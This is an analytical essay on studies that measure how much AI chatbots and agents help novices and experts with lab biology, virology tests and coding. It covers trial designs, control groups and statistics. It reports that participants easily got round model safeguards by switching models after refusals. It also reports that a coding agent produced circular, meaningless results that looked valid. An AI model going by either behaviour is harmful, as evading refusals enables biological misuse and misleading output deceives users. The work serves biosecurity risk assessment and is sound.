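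In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, concentrated on the DNA task, where people with chatbots had done slightly worse than people without. The first step of that task needed no manual skill. Participants had to pick the right materials from a stock and choose a way to combine them, using data that they could give to a chatbot.

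In the original analysis, 60 people in the chatbot group requested materials, 56 of them requested the right ones, and 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded. These figures overstate how many people knew what to do but failed at the bench, because many had ordered several materials, including the right ones, and the notebooks showed that they often then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials, and 4 more used the right materials with the wrong method. This leaves at most 29 people with a workable plan. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41%.

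The 41% is a ceiling for the whole group, since the 31 people with an unworkable plan might have failed at the bench anyway. People who got the plan right may also have been more careful. With only 29 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%. Hands-on skill was a real obstacle too, since 17 people with a workable plan still failed, but an unworkable plan may have stopped about half of the 60 first.

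#### Testing the model alone on one step

A wrong plan isn't necessarily the model's fault. The participant might have left out data that the model needed, or ignored a correct answer. Researchers can separate these causes by giving the model the planning step on its own:

- If the model fails even with a complete, well-written prompt, it lacks the ability.
- If it succeeds with that prompt but fails with the prompts that participants typed, the trouble lies in how novices ask, or in how badly the model copes with a poor question.
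- If it succeeds with both, the participants had access to good advice and didn't use it.

Any failures among people with a workable plan then come from the laboratory work. This is an agent-alone arm for a single step, which is possible even when no machine can do the rest of the task. It also takes far fewer resources than eight weeks in the laboratory.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 avoid several of the serious errors that participants' chatbots made, and cope much better with poor prompts. A 2026 model recommended the right materials and method where a 2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. So at least part of what stopped these novices was a weakness in the models, which developers have since reduced.

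If newer models had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, a rough estimate is that about 25 of the 77 people in the group (32%) would have succeeded, compared with 18% in the internet-only group. That one planning step would have turned a slightly negative uplift on this task into a gain of about 14 points. The true figure would probably be lower, for the reasons that make 41% a ceiling, but it would still be a mistake to treat the 2025 result as a permanent fact about novices.

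The recount of 60 people covers only the chatbot group. To know whether the chatbots misled people or merely failed to help them, we would want the same count for the internet-only group, who had to work out the plan from web pages. In the original analysis, the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but a request could count as correct even if the person later used something else.

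### What the internet-only group can settle

The internet-only group's results are informative on their own. With no training and no AI, more than half of the group kept cells growing to the required standard, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor. The researchers had expected far fewer to succeed. Five people completed all three core tasks. If success at assembling DNA and producing the virus were unrelated, only about 2% of the group would have managed both, but nearly 7% did. A few capable or persistent people seem able to make substantial progress in eight weeks with search engines and instructional videos.

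Four untrained people with chatbots completed the steps that model making a virus, but so did five people without chatbots. Without the internet-only group, the trial could easily have looked like evidence of serious danger.

However, the finding applies only to the conditions of the trial. The chatbots dated from mid-2025, and participants had about 156 hours of working time in a laboratory that others had equipped. They did not have to obtain materials or set anything up. The researchers warn against using the result to estimate the worst case or what novices could do with tools built on top of the models.

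The missing arms also limit what we can conclude about danger. No experts attempted the same tasks under the same conditions, so we don't know whether 5% and 7% are close to what a trained technician would manage in eight weeks or far from it, and we can't calculate how much of the gap between novices and experts the model closed. The lack of an agent-alone arm matters less in this trial because the participants did all the physical work. It would matter a great deal in a task done entirely on a computer, because the model could be doing everything.

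### When AI is hard to take away

In 2025, Active Site could still run a control group without AI, though it needed two layers of firewalls to do so. This will get harder because ordinary search includes AI summaries, and blocking them leaves the control group with a version of the web that hardly anyone outside the study uses.

Hidden AI use in the control group makes the measured uplift too small, but a habit of relying on chatbots can make it too large. People used to asking a chatbot may have become worse at searching, or may never have learned, so a control group of such people could do worse than novices did before chatbots existed. The measured uplift would then overstate what AI has added to the older web, even if it correctly describes what today's novices would lose without AI.

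Contamination is the easier of the two to quantify. In the invented example where 10% of novices succeed with the internet and 50% with the agent, the control group's success rate would rise to about 23% if a third of the group secretly used an equally good agent. The measured uplift would fall from 40 points to 27, and detecting it would take about 47 people per arm instead of 17. If the researchers know how many people broke the rules, they can recover the original 40 points by dividing 27 by two-thirds, the share of the control group that followed the rules. This assumes that AI helps rule-breakers as much as everyone else and that people are honest about using it. In Active Site's trial, 4 rule-breakers out of 76 would have reduced the measured uplift by about a twentieth even if they had all used AI the whole time.

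#### Participants who won't give it up

Firewalls don't help if people refuse to join the control group. The AI evaluator METR had this problem when it tried to repeat its best-known experiment, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). In the first version, in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

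The second version began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They were experts, with a median of ten years' experience. Each programmer described the tasks they intended to do, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI, so the same person worked with AI on some tasks and without it on others. Over more than 800 tasks, AI shortened the work by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

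METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because they leave out some programmers and tasks. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One held back tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

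A randomised trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if participants leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, each of which would take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the programmer submits only the first six, the measured saving will be 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the other four tasks are never randomised.

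An independent reanalysis gives some support to METR's explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on the tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the programmers had at least some idea of where AI would help, and withholding such tasks probably lowered the measured speed-up. The reanalysis can't measure the effect on tasks that nobody submitted.

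Other problems appeared after the random assignment. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the hardest tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was. Programmers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate, but describes its data as only very weak evidence of how much larger.

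It isn't clear how far this applies to novices. In Active Site's trial, 13 people with chatbots and 12 without them dropped out or missed too many sessions, so there was no sign that people were abandoning the internet-only group. The trial paid participants by the hour, gave them a bonus for completing the protocol and excluded anyone who refused random assignment. But it tested chatbots on manual work, and trials of agents may differ. A novice without an agent may spend hours failing at tasks that an experienced programmer could still do slowly. If keen AI users start avoiding such trials, the remaining participants will tend to be those who benefit least from an agent.

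#### Asking people and estimating the baseline

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people how much AI helps them, but the answers tend to be much higher than the experimental results. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) also cites a self-reported figure of around four times for researchers, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, but advises a great deal of caution about it. Not all of these figures measure time saved on a task. People also estimate their own speed-ups poorly, as METR found in its first programming study.

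*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes estimating the baseline instead of measuring it. Researchers would estimate how long a task would have taken a person in 2022, then time somebody doing it with the latest agent. Fifty tasks of about an hour each would cost around $10,000 for each new model. Nobody would have to work without AI, but any error in the estimate would make the reported speed-up wrong. If a task estimated at 80 hours would really have taken 40, the reported speed-up would be twice the true one.

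### An older model as the control

Researchers can also give everyone AI and compare a new model with an old one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design, intended to measure how much AI speeds up researchers. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model).

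People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, which METR reports as a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design avoids both problems in the programming study. Participants don't have to give up AI, and they can't hold back the tasks on which AI would help most, because the researchers choose the task.

The 1.8 figure counts human working time, not the cost of running the model or the time until the job is done. It would also overstate the speedup if the Opus group stopped improving before the end. If that group had reached its final level after five hours, the newer model would have got people there only about 1.1 times as fast, although dividing eight by 4.4 would still give 1.8. Checking this requires the full progress curves for both groups.

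A comparison between two groups of people with AI doesn't show what the people contributed. Suppose novices succeed 50% of the time with an old agent and 80% with a new one, while the old agent alone succeeds 5% of the time and the new one 78%. The trial would measure the 30-point gain but not the more important change, the drop in the human contribution from 45 points to 2. Researchers could measure that drop by running both agents alone on the same task, which is easy because the task is fixed.

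#### What the older model gains and loses as a baseline

A control group that uses an older model suits a company deciding whether to release its next model. It may also make the comparison fairer. Participants in Active Site's trial knew whether they had a chatbot, which could have affected how hard they tried. If both groups used the same interface, participants might not be able to tell which model they had, at least until one proved noticeably better.

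A trial that uses an older model as the control doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with the internet alone. If the new model adds nothing, both models might be useless for the task, or the old one might already let novices complete it almost every time. The difference between the arms is the same in both cases, but a risk assessor would draw opposite conclusions from them. Success rates help, but without an internet-only arm, a rate of 50% could be due to AI or to an easy task. The reference point also moves with each release, so small gains could add up to a large one that no single trial shows (the "boiling frog" problem).

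Some evidence from everyday programming suggests that the choice between these baselines can greatly change the result. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers who had been using it went back to older models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written article, summarises a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, which found that the rate at which projects accepted these developers' work barely changed. Adopting a coding agent in the first place had made a far larger difference than moving to a better model. A study would therefore find almost no uplift if its comparison group used an older model, but substantial uplift if the group had no agent.

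This result doesn't contradict METR's figure of 1.8, because those developers were not randomly assigned and accepted work is a very different outcome from the speed of a script. Two weeks may also be too short for the effect of a weaker model to show up in what projects accept. The result is still a good reason not to treat the two kinds of control as interchangeable.

Companies also update and withdraw their models, so a later study may be unable to use the same control. A model that anyone can download would last longer, because researchers can keep the exact version. It would also suit studies of misuse, since attackers can keep it too.

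For novices in a laboratory, it may be possible to have both baselines. Active Site intends its 2025 results to serve as a reference for later studies. A new trial could repeat the same tasks with a current agent and compare the results with those of the 76 internet-only participants from 2025, who worked before AI had spread further through the web. The two groups would not be randomly assigned, so differences between the participants, and perhaps the laboratories, could affect the comparison. Researchers could check for this by giving another group the 2025 chatbots, if these are still available. The old control group would be reasonable to use if about 5% of that group completed the core tasks, as in the original trial, but a rate of 20% would mean that something other than the model had changed.

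## A biology study with novices, experts and models working alone

Active Site's trial had no expert arm and no agent-alone arm. Eight days later, in February 2026, a study by Zhang and colleagues compared novices who had only the internet, novices who also had language models, experts without AI, and models working alone. Most of the team came from the AI data company Scale AI and from SecureBio. The study lacks only one of the five arms, experts with AI. Every task took place on a computer, so a model could in principle do all of it. However, this is not yet a study of agents, because the participants used chatbots and, on most of the tests, the models alone just answered questions.

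### Two cohorts and eight sets of tasks

Ten people with backgrounds such as English literature, film and psychology answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models in a within-subjects design. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did the long coding tasks. They usually did one task each and in only one condition, so this part was between-subjects.

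*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the study a randomised trial, but that is true only of the coding tasks. The ten people in the other cohort switched conditions in a fixed order. Someone who had learned some virology from a model could therefore use that knowledge to answer the next question without a model, which would make the uplift look smaller.

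Zhang and colleagues classed participants as biology novices based on their self-reported backgrounds. Some of these novices had evaluated language models or written prompts for them, so the group may have been better than most at using AI. One who answered without a model wrote of relying on "past wet lab work", so a few may have known more biology than novices usually do.

The tasks came from eight sets. In SecureBio's three tests on virology, human pathogens and molecular biology, people must pick out every correct statement from a list, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. LAB-Bench covers practical research skills, Humanity's Last Exam covers expert knowledge more broadly, and World Class Biology requires short written answers on things that few specialists know. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three coding tasks, one of which is to design short DNA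 fragments that join into a longer sequence. The last set was a virology design project in six parts. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a question to 13 hours for the project.

Participants in the AI condition could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers added Claude Opus 4 after Anthropic released it halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it. Once an hour, participants could also ask Google's Deep Research to search the web and write a report. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

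### The scores

Scores run from 0 to 1, so 0.277 means 27.7%. A dash marks a score that the text of the paper does not state.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | – |
| Human pathogens | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | 0.411 (average) |
| Molecular biology | – | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 0.422 | – | 0.605 |
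| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 0.278 | – | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) |
| DNA fragments (coding) | 0.167 | 0.778 | – | – |
| Long virology project | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – |

Novices with models beat novices without them on seven of the eight sets. The headline odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to a rise in adjusted accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance, objects that the multiplier hides how low 17% is. The objection is fair, but the adjusted figure is also lower than every raw score in the table for novices with models, who got two in five questions right on some tests. The adjusted figure presumably describes a typical question in the statistical model rather than an average over the tests.

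The uplift is probably the best-supported result in the study. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is far from 1, and the two groups worked on the same questions under the same time limits. But only ten people answered most of the questions, so the size of the uplift could be quite different in another group. Participants also knew which condition they were in, and may have tried less hard without a model.

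On the virology test, the share of the expert gap closed is

(0.277 − 0.051) / (0.222 − 0.051) = 0.226 / 0.171 ≈ 1.3

The models therefore closed about 130% of the gap between novices and experts, and 150% of the gap on the pathogen test. Taken at face value, these figures mean that untrained people with a chatbot did better than trained people.

### Did the novices really match experts?

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. The novices had up to 90 minutes on the same tests. If another hour had raised the experts' score on the virology test from 22% to 35%, models would have closed 76% of the gap between novices and experts instead of 130%.

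It is unclear whether extra time would have helped the experts that much. It did little for novices without models, whose scores barely changed between half-hourly checks. But an expert could use an extra hour to read papers or check a doubtful statement, while a novice who doesn't understand the question can't do much with it.

It also isn't clear that the novices with models beat the experts on the virology and pathogen tests, or lost to them on the molecular biology test, because each difference is within the margin of error. Two participants answered each of the 60 virology questions. If that means two in each condition, the novices with models gave about 120 answers, and their score has a 95% margin of about ±8 points. They led the experts by 5.5 points. On the pathogen test, they led by 10 points, and 80 answers give a margin of about ±11. On the molecular biology test, they trailed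 by 7 points, with a margin of about ±10. The true margins are wider, because the same ten people gave all the answers and the experts' scores also have errors.

The results better support a weaker conclusion, that novices with models got at least most of the way to the level of experts who had no AI and half an hour at most. Counting only the chance error in the 27.7% figure, these novices closed between 85% and 180% of the gap on the virology test. That may matter more to a risk assessor than which group scored highest.

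#### Experts with five hours

On the coding tasks, novices with models outscored experts by a margin that lack of time can't explain. Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of Python. The experts couldn't use AI and had up to five hours per task, the same limit as Zhang's novices. On the DNA fragment task, twelve experts averaged 0.33. The novices averaged 0.778 with models, about 0.45 higher than the experts, and 0.167 without models.

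Liu and colleagues think their coding format probably held the experts back. An expert would normally do this job with dedicated design software rather than by writing a program, and several experts made coding errors. Liu and colleagues also think early feedback on the experts' work would have improved their scores, and they recommend letting experts use their normal tools in future.

The share of the gap closed on this task is about 375%, mostly because the experts scored little higher than untrained people. The experts' score of 0.33 has a standard error of 0.12, so it is not clearly different from the 0.167 scored by novices with a search engine. The result is therefore weak evidence that novices with models matched experts, but good evidence that the models gave novices a large advantage over the internet alone.

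### Did the models do better without the novices?

On the molecular biology test, the human contribution was 0.253 − 0.492, or about −24 points. On LAB-Bench it was −18 points. Both figures apparently use the score of the best model on each test. Choosing that model after seeing the results inflates the model scores, but probably by a few points rather than 24.

The models also got only one plain prompt, while participants could spend an hour and a half asking follow-up questions, comparing models and searching the web. Better elicitation would probably have widened the models' lead. The finding that novices lowered the models' scores therefore holds on the molecular biology test. It is less certain on LAB-Bench because there were only 28 questions.

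On the pathogen test, novices working with models scored 0.413 and the average model alone scored 0.411, so the novices added 0.2 percentage points. But a novice with several models need not rely on an average one, and the best model must have scored at least 0.411. Refusals may also have lowered the average. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of this test, which would have greatly reduced its score if refusals counted as wrong answers.

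A separate study, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025), found that o3, one of the models available to the novices, did about twice as well as expert virologists on the virology test's questions without images. Doubling the experts' 22% gives a rough estimate of 44% for o3 alone, which would put the human contribution at about −17 points. This estimate could be off by quite a lot because the two studies did not use exactly the same questions.

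The choice of model matters just as much in coding. In Liu and colleagues' tests of agents that could run their own code, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.96 on the DNA fragment task, while Claude Opus 4 scored 0.71 on the attempts it didn't refuse. The novices scored 0.778, so the human contribution is −18 points if Sonnet 4 is the baseline and +7 if Opus 4 is.

#### Two exceptions

On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 0.278, higher than the best model working alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on less structured, open-ended tasks.

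Eighteen questions provide weak evidence for that idea. Five right answers out of 18 would give a score of 0.278, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 51%, and the best model's score falls well within that range. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this test early because a few participants had found the questions online. The questions may not have been open-ended, since the study lists the test as one where people select a single answer, and one participant's notes discuss "answer choice C".

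The other exception is the long virology project, where novices scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone received the published paper that describes the central method and had two hours to study it. Zhang and colleagues think the models had less to add because participants could read about the method instead of having to search for it. That is plausible, but testing it would require another group without the paper. Scores with models also fell slightly as the work went on, so some of the models' advice may have hurt performance.

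According to Scale AI's own summary of the study, the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. The DNA fragment task fits that pattern, but the 13-hour project, the longest of all, showed no uplift.

The project does not allow a fair comparison between novices assisted by models and models working alone. Unlike the novices, the models did not get the paper, although they consistently found the right literature themselves. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts and scored zero for those refusals. The participants' instructions also left out a section worth 3 of the 10 marks in the final part, so the researchers marked people on the other seven and the models on all ten. These problems do not affect the comparison between the two groups of novices, because both had the same paper and instructions.

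#### Newer models on the same tests

Models working alone have since improved a great deal. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the virology test, 64.7% on the pathogen test and 56.2% on the molecular biology test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives scores of about 54% on virology and 60% on molecular biology for the next model. Both models scored higher than every expert on these tests, though many of the experts had answered only some of the questions.

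These scores are roughly double what the 2025 novices scored with models on virology and molecular biology. The difference doesn't measure what a human contributes today, because nobody in the study used the newer models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, novices might still score 28% on virology, or they might copy its answers and score 54%, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what a novice could do now.

### Why did the novices trail the models?

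Zhang and colleagues attribute the models' lead to how people used them. They think participants did not get the models' best performance and sometimes relied on them too little. To study this, they had a language model label the behaviour recorded in participants' notes, without telling it which condition each person was in.

By this count, 80.5% of participants with models asked for a direct answer at some point, 83.1% tried to verify what a model had told them, and 51.9% were unsure which model to believe when comparing answers. These percentages fit a total of 77, not the 57 people in the study, so the count probably includes some people more than once, perhaps once for each test they took.

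A novice who checks a model's answer may not be able to tell a good correction from a bad one. When participants reported being 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without them. Advising participants to overrule the model only when they were certain would therefore not have helped much.

Under all-or-nothing marking, one bad correction makes the whole question wrong. Suppose a question has seven statements and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole question right 0.9⁷ of the time, or 48%. If a novice's changes reduce the 90% to 82%, the pair gets 0.82⁷ right, or 25%. The real scores on the molecular biology test were close to these, at 49% for the model and 25% for the pair. Novices could therefore have produced the entire gap by changing about one statement in twelve from right to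 wrong.

The study also found that participants who deferred more to the models did better. This fits the view that participants relied on the models too little, but the study did not assign anyone to defer. Participants may have deferred to the models when several of them agreed, which is more likely on easy questions. Zhang and colleagues also describe the participants as highly deferential, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on too little trust.

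Other explanations fit the scores equally well:

- Participants may have used weaker models than the one that did best alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled a third of all messages, and the rest went to a mixture of others.
- They may have asked the wrong question. One noticed that a model was looking for the best answers when the task was to find all the correct ones.
- They may have stopped too soon. The researchers paid them by the hour, mostly with no bonus for a right answer.

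The groups' scores can't distinguish these from bad corrections, but the chat logs might. The platform recorded every query except those to Deep Research, and participants handed in their Deep Research reports. Researchers could count how often a model gave the right answer but the participant submitted a wrong one, much as Rodriguez and colleagues did with the plans in Active Site's transcripts.

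### Did safeguards get in the way?

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting round safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the figure is the share of those participants whose notes did not mention such difficulty, and the questions they answered after each task did not ask about refusals. The labelling may also be unreliable, since it recorded an "LLM refusal" for 22.1% of participants without models, almost the same as for those with them (24.7%).

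*Novice Uplift?* argues that the low rate of complaints is unsurprising because only the long virology project was sensitive enough to trigger safeguards. But when SecureBio ran the tests on Claude Opus 4, it refused most of the pathogen test and over half of the molecular biology test, so at least one available model treated the questions as sensitive. Few participants used that model, and anyone who met a refusal could switch to another. The study gives some reason to think that one cautious model offers little protection when people have several to choose from, though it can't show how often people switched because of a refusal.

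### From the screen to the laboratory

*From Protocol to Pipette* takes this study and Active Site's trial as a sign that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. That may be broadly right, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that bad plans also seem to have stopped many of Active Site's novices before their manual skill was tested.

The commentary also raises a case that neither study covers, in which a novice plans the work with AI and trained staff or robots carry it out. In a small demonstration of part of this, Liu and colleagues asked o4-mini to program a liquid-handling robot to perform a standard procedure for joining DNA. All three attempts worked, with a human assistant supplying photographs of the equipment, telling the model where the materials were, running each program and passing back any error messages.

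The model did better in the laboratory than when it tested its own programs in a simulator. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model not always checking its work thoroughly. In the laboratory, a person kept running the program and passing on error messages until the errors stopped. This helped, but it requires no knowledge of biology, and an agent that reliably ran its own checks could do it too. The researchers still had to prepare the materials and confirm that the DNA was correct, which a novice might find much harder.

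## Experiments that compare AI-assisted people with experts

Novices using language models outscored experts on a virology test in Zhang and colleagues' study. Without the models, the same novices scored far below the experts, so their scores with the models did not mean they had expert knowledge.

A claim that novices with AI "match experts" could refer to their output, their skill, or their ability to notice and fix problems in the work, and each of these needs a separate test.

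| Meaning of "match" | Test |
|---|---|
| Equal output | Experts and AI-assisted novices do the same task. |
| Equal skill | Both groups do a similar task after the novices lose the AI. |
| Equal ability to notice and repair failure | Both groups do a task that contains an error or takes an unfamiliar turn, and the novices keep the AI. |

Somebody planning an attack may need only the agent's output. Their own skill matters if a company closes their account partway through, or if some of the work has to happen away from a computer. The ability to fix the agent's mistakes matters more in longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, an expert who catches and fixes half of the mistakes succeeds on a single step 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a novice who catches none. Over ten steps, the expert succeeds 60% of the time and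 the novice 35%. A short test can therefore make novices look almost as good as experts, even when experts would do much better on a long task.

### Consultants doing data science

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested both output and skill in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. In spring 2024, 573 consultants at BCG started the experiment and 487 finished. More than 60% had never coded or knew only the basics. The researchers randomly gave some of them ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and training in how to use it. They trained the rest to use Google and question-and-answer websites for programmers. Each person did two of three 90-minute data science tasks. As a benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI.

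An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, gives the consultants' scores relative to that benchmark. The last column here can be calculated from the other two.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Share of the expert gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 points below | 14 points below | 78% |
| Statistics | 32 points below | 12 points below | 63% |
| Prediction | 43 points below | 26 points below | 40% |

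In the study by Wiles and colleagues, ChatGPT helped consultants on every task, but they still scored below the data scientists. The gaps in statistics and prediction were large enough to rule out equal performance. In coding, the 14-point gap was within the margin of error. That doesn't show that the consultants matched the data scientists, which would require a non-inferiority test.

The coding score also gives credit for each correct step. Only five of the 167 consultants (about 3%) who submitted coding work with ChatGPT got the whole answer right, and nobody without it did. The prediction score measures how far each consultant's answer was from the nearest data scientist's answer. It counts every data scientist's answer as perfect, even where they disagreed with each other, so the 40% is probably too low.

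The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong if a consultant simply let it answer. A wrong final answer can still contain most of the correct steps, so on the coding score ChatGPT alone might have come close to the consultants who used it. The consultants may therefore have contributed less than the task design makes it appear.

Afterwards, the consultants answered five technical questions without ChatGPT. Those who had used it for the tasks did no better than the control group, so there was no sign that producing much better work had taught them much. This is a fairly crude test of learning, because five questions can't detect small gains and one of them only asked for the chance of three heads in three coin tosses. The data scientists didn't take the test, so it doesn't show how far either group was from expert knowledge.

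Using ChatGPT also seems to have made people worse at judging when it would fail. When asked about four problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve, people who had used it rated its chances of solving them 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did.

### A finished notebook with a hidden flaw

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, tested whether people notice a flaw in work that looks complete. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes with GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task, which the company had used in hiring, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated.

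When it worked alone, the agent made up a "left the company" label from some of the data and then predicted that label from the same data, so its accuracy of around 90% or more was meaningless. A participant had to understand how the model worked to see the problem.

Ma and colleagues used self-rated skill in data science to divide the participants into 8 experts and 12 novices. Both groups had the agent, so the difference between them measures the remaining value of expertise, EA − NA. It depends heavily on the outcome:

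| Outcome | Experts with the agent | Novices with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the work | About 15 points lower | About 15 points higher |
| Validity of the work | 59% | 50% |
| Understanding of the work afterwards | 51% | 22% |

People who left more decisions to the agent finished more of the task but understood less of what they had made. Both relationships were statistically significant, even with so few people. Two designers handed in complete notebooks and scored zero for understanding, while one data scientist understood everything and completed an eighth of the task.

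Ma and colleagues also write that participants who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid work, but the evidence for that is weaker. Those who delegated the implementation averaged 52% for validity, compared with 62% for those who steered it by hand, but the researchers could grade only 17 notebooks for validity. The difference in validity between people with high and low understanding was similar in size and not statistically significant.

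Experts weren't much better than novices at catching the flaw. Of the 15 people who built a model, 11 built a circular one (7 of 9 novices and 4 of 6 experts), and none of the 11 noticed. The only two participants who spotted or deliberately avoided the problem were data scientists by profession, so general competence may not be enough to catch it.

Part of the difficulty was unrelated to AI. In a further exercise, participants reviewed another flawed analysis without the agent. About 70% objected that it left out people who did not use the product under study, but nobody noticed that the written conclusions ignored correlations close to zero. If experts often miss errors like this, catching as many errors as they do is a low standard.

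The time limit probably made expertise look less useful. Job applicants had several days for the task, and experts who spend half an hour exploring the data may need more time to finish. The study also had no group without the agent, so it can't show whether novices with the agent match unaided experts.

### Giving biologists a language model

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was an early trial of experts with AI. It compared 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience with 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

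The trial doesn't show that experts benefited over three times as much as students, because OpenAI gave only the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. With GPT-4, the students reached the level of unaided experts on two of the five tasks. But the students were older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, and OpenAI advised against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the two groups. GPT-4 also had no tools, so the trial provides little evidence about agents.

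#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran a more demanding trial for its 2026 Claude Mythos Preview system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It gave biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defence, up to 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus. The group with Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for the group with only the internet.

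A protocol that scores 0.64 may still not work. The graders also checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The internet-only group had 6 people.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
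| Mythos Preview alone, as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Mythos Preview substantially improved the biologists' work, but nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked, and even the best one had two critical failures. The differences between models are less certain than they appear in the table. People with Opus 4.6 did worse than people with the older Opus 4.5, but they had three days to fit in their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.5 group had four.

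The agent alone did about as well as the biologists using the same model. All five of its protocols scored at or above the middle of the biologists' range. Having a PhD in biology made no visible difference to the average result, but with only 12 people and 5 runs, the study could have missed a sizable effect in either direction. The best protocol came from a person working with the model, but this was more likely because there were more people than runs.

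Such a result could mean that expertise no longer matters, or that these participants lacked the relevant expertise. Although they were experts compared with the public, they were novices next to someone who works on this type of virus. In the same system card, Anthropic reports that specialists in virology and biological defence consistently developed largely feasible attack scenarios using Mythos Preview. In a separate trial, ten biologists with PhDs but no such background produced only plans with serious gaps.

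Anthropic takes this contrast as evidence that the model multiplies existing ability. That may be right, but the specialists judged the feasibility of their own scenarios, while outside experts graded the biologists' plans. Neither exercise shows what the specialists could have done without the model.

#### Specialists and generalists

Two later system cards describe a more direct comparison, in which teams planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired someone skilled in using language models with either a biologist who specialised in plant disease or a general microbiologist.

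In June 2026, two of the three generalist teams using Claude Mythos 5 beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic suggested that the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. However, if specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. With only six teams, specialists could easily have a modest advantage that the results don't show.

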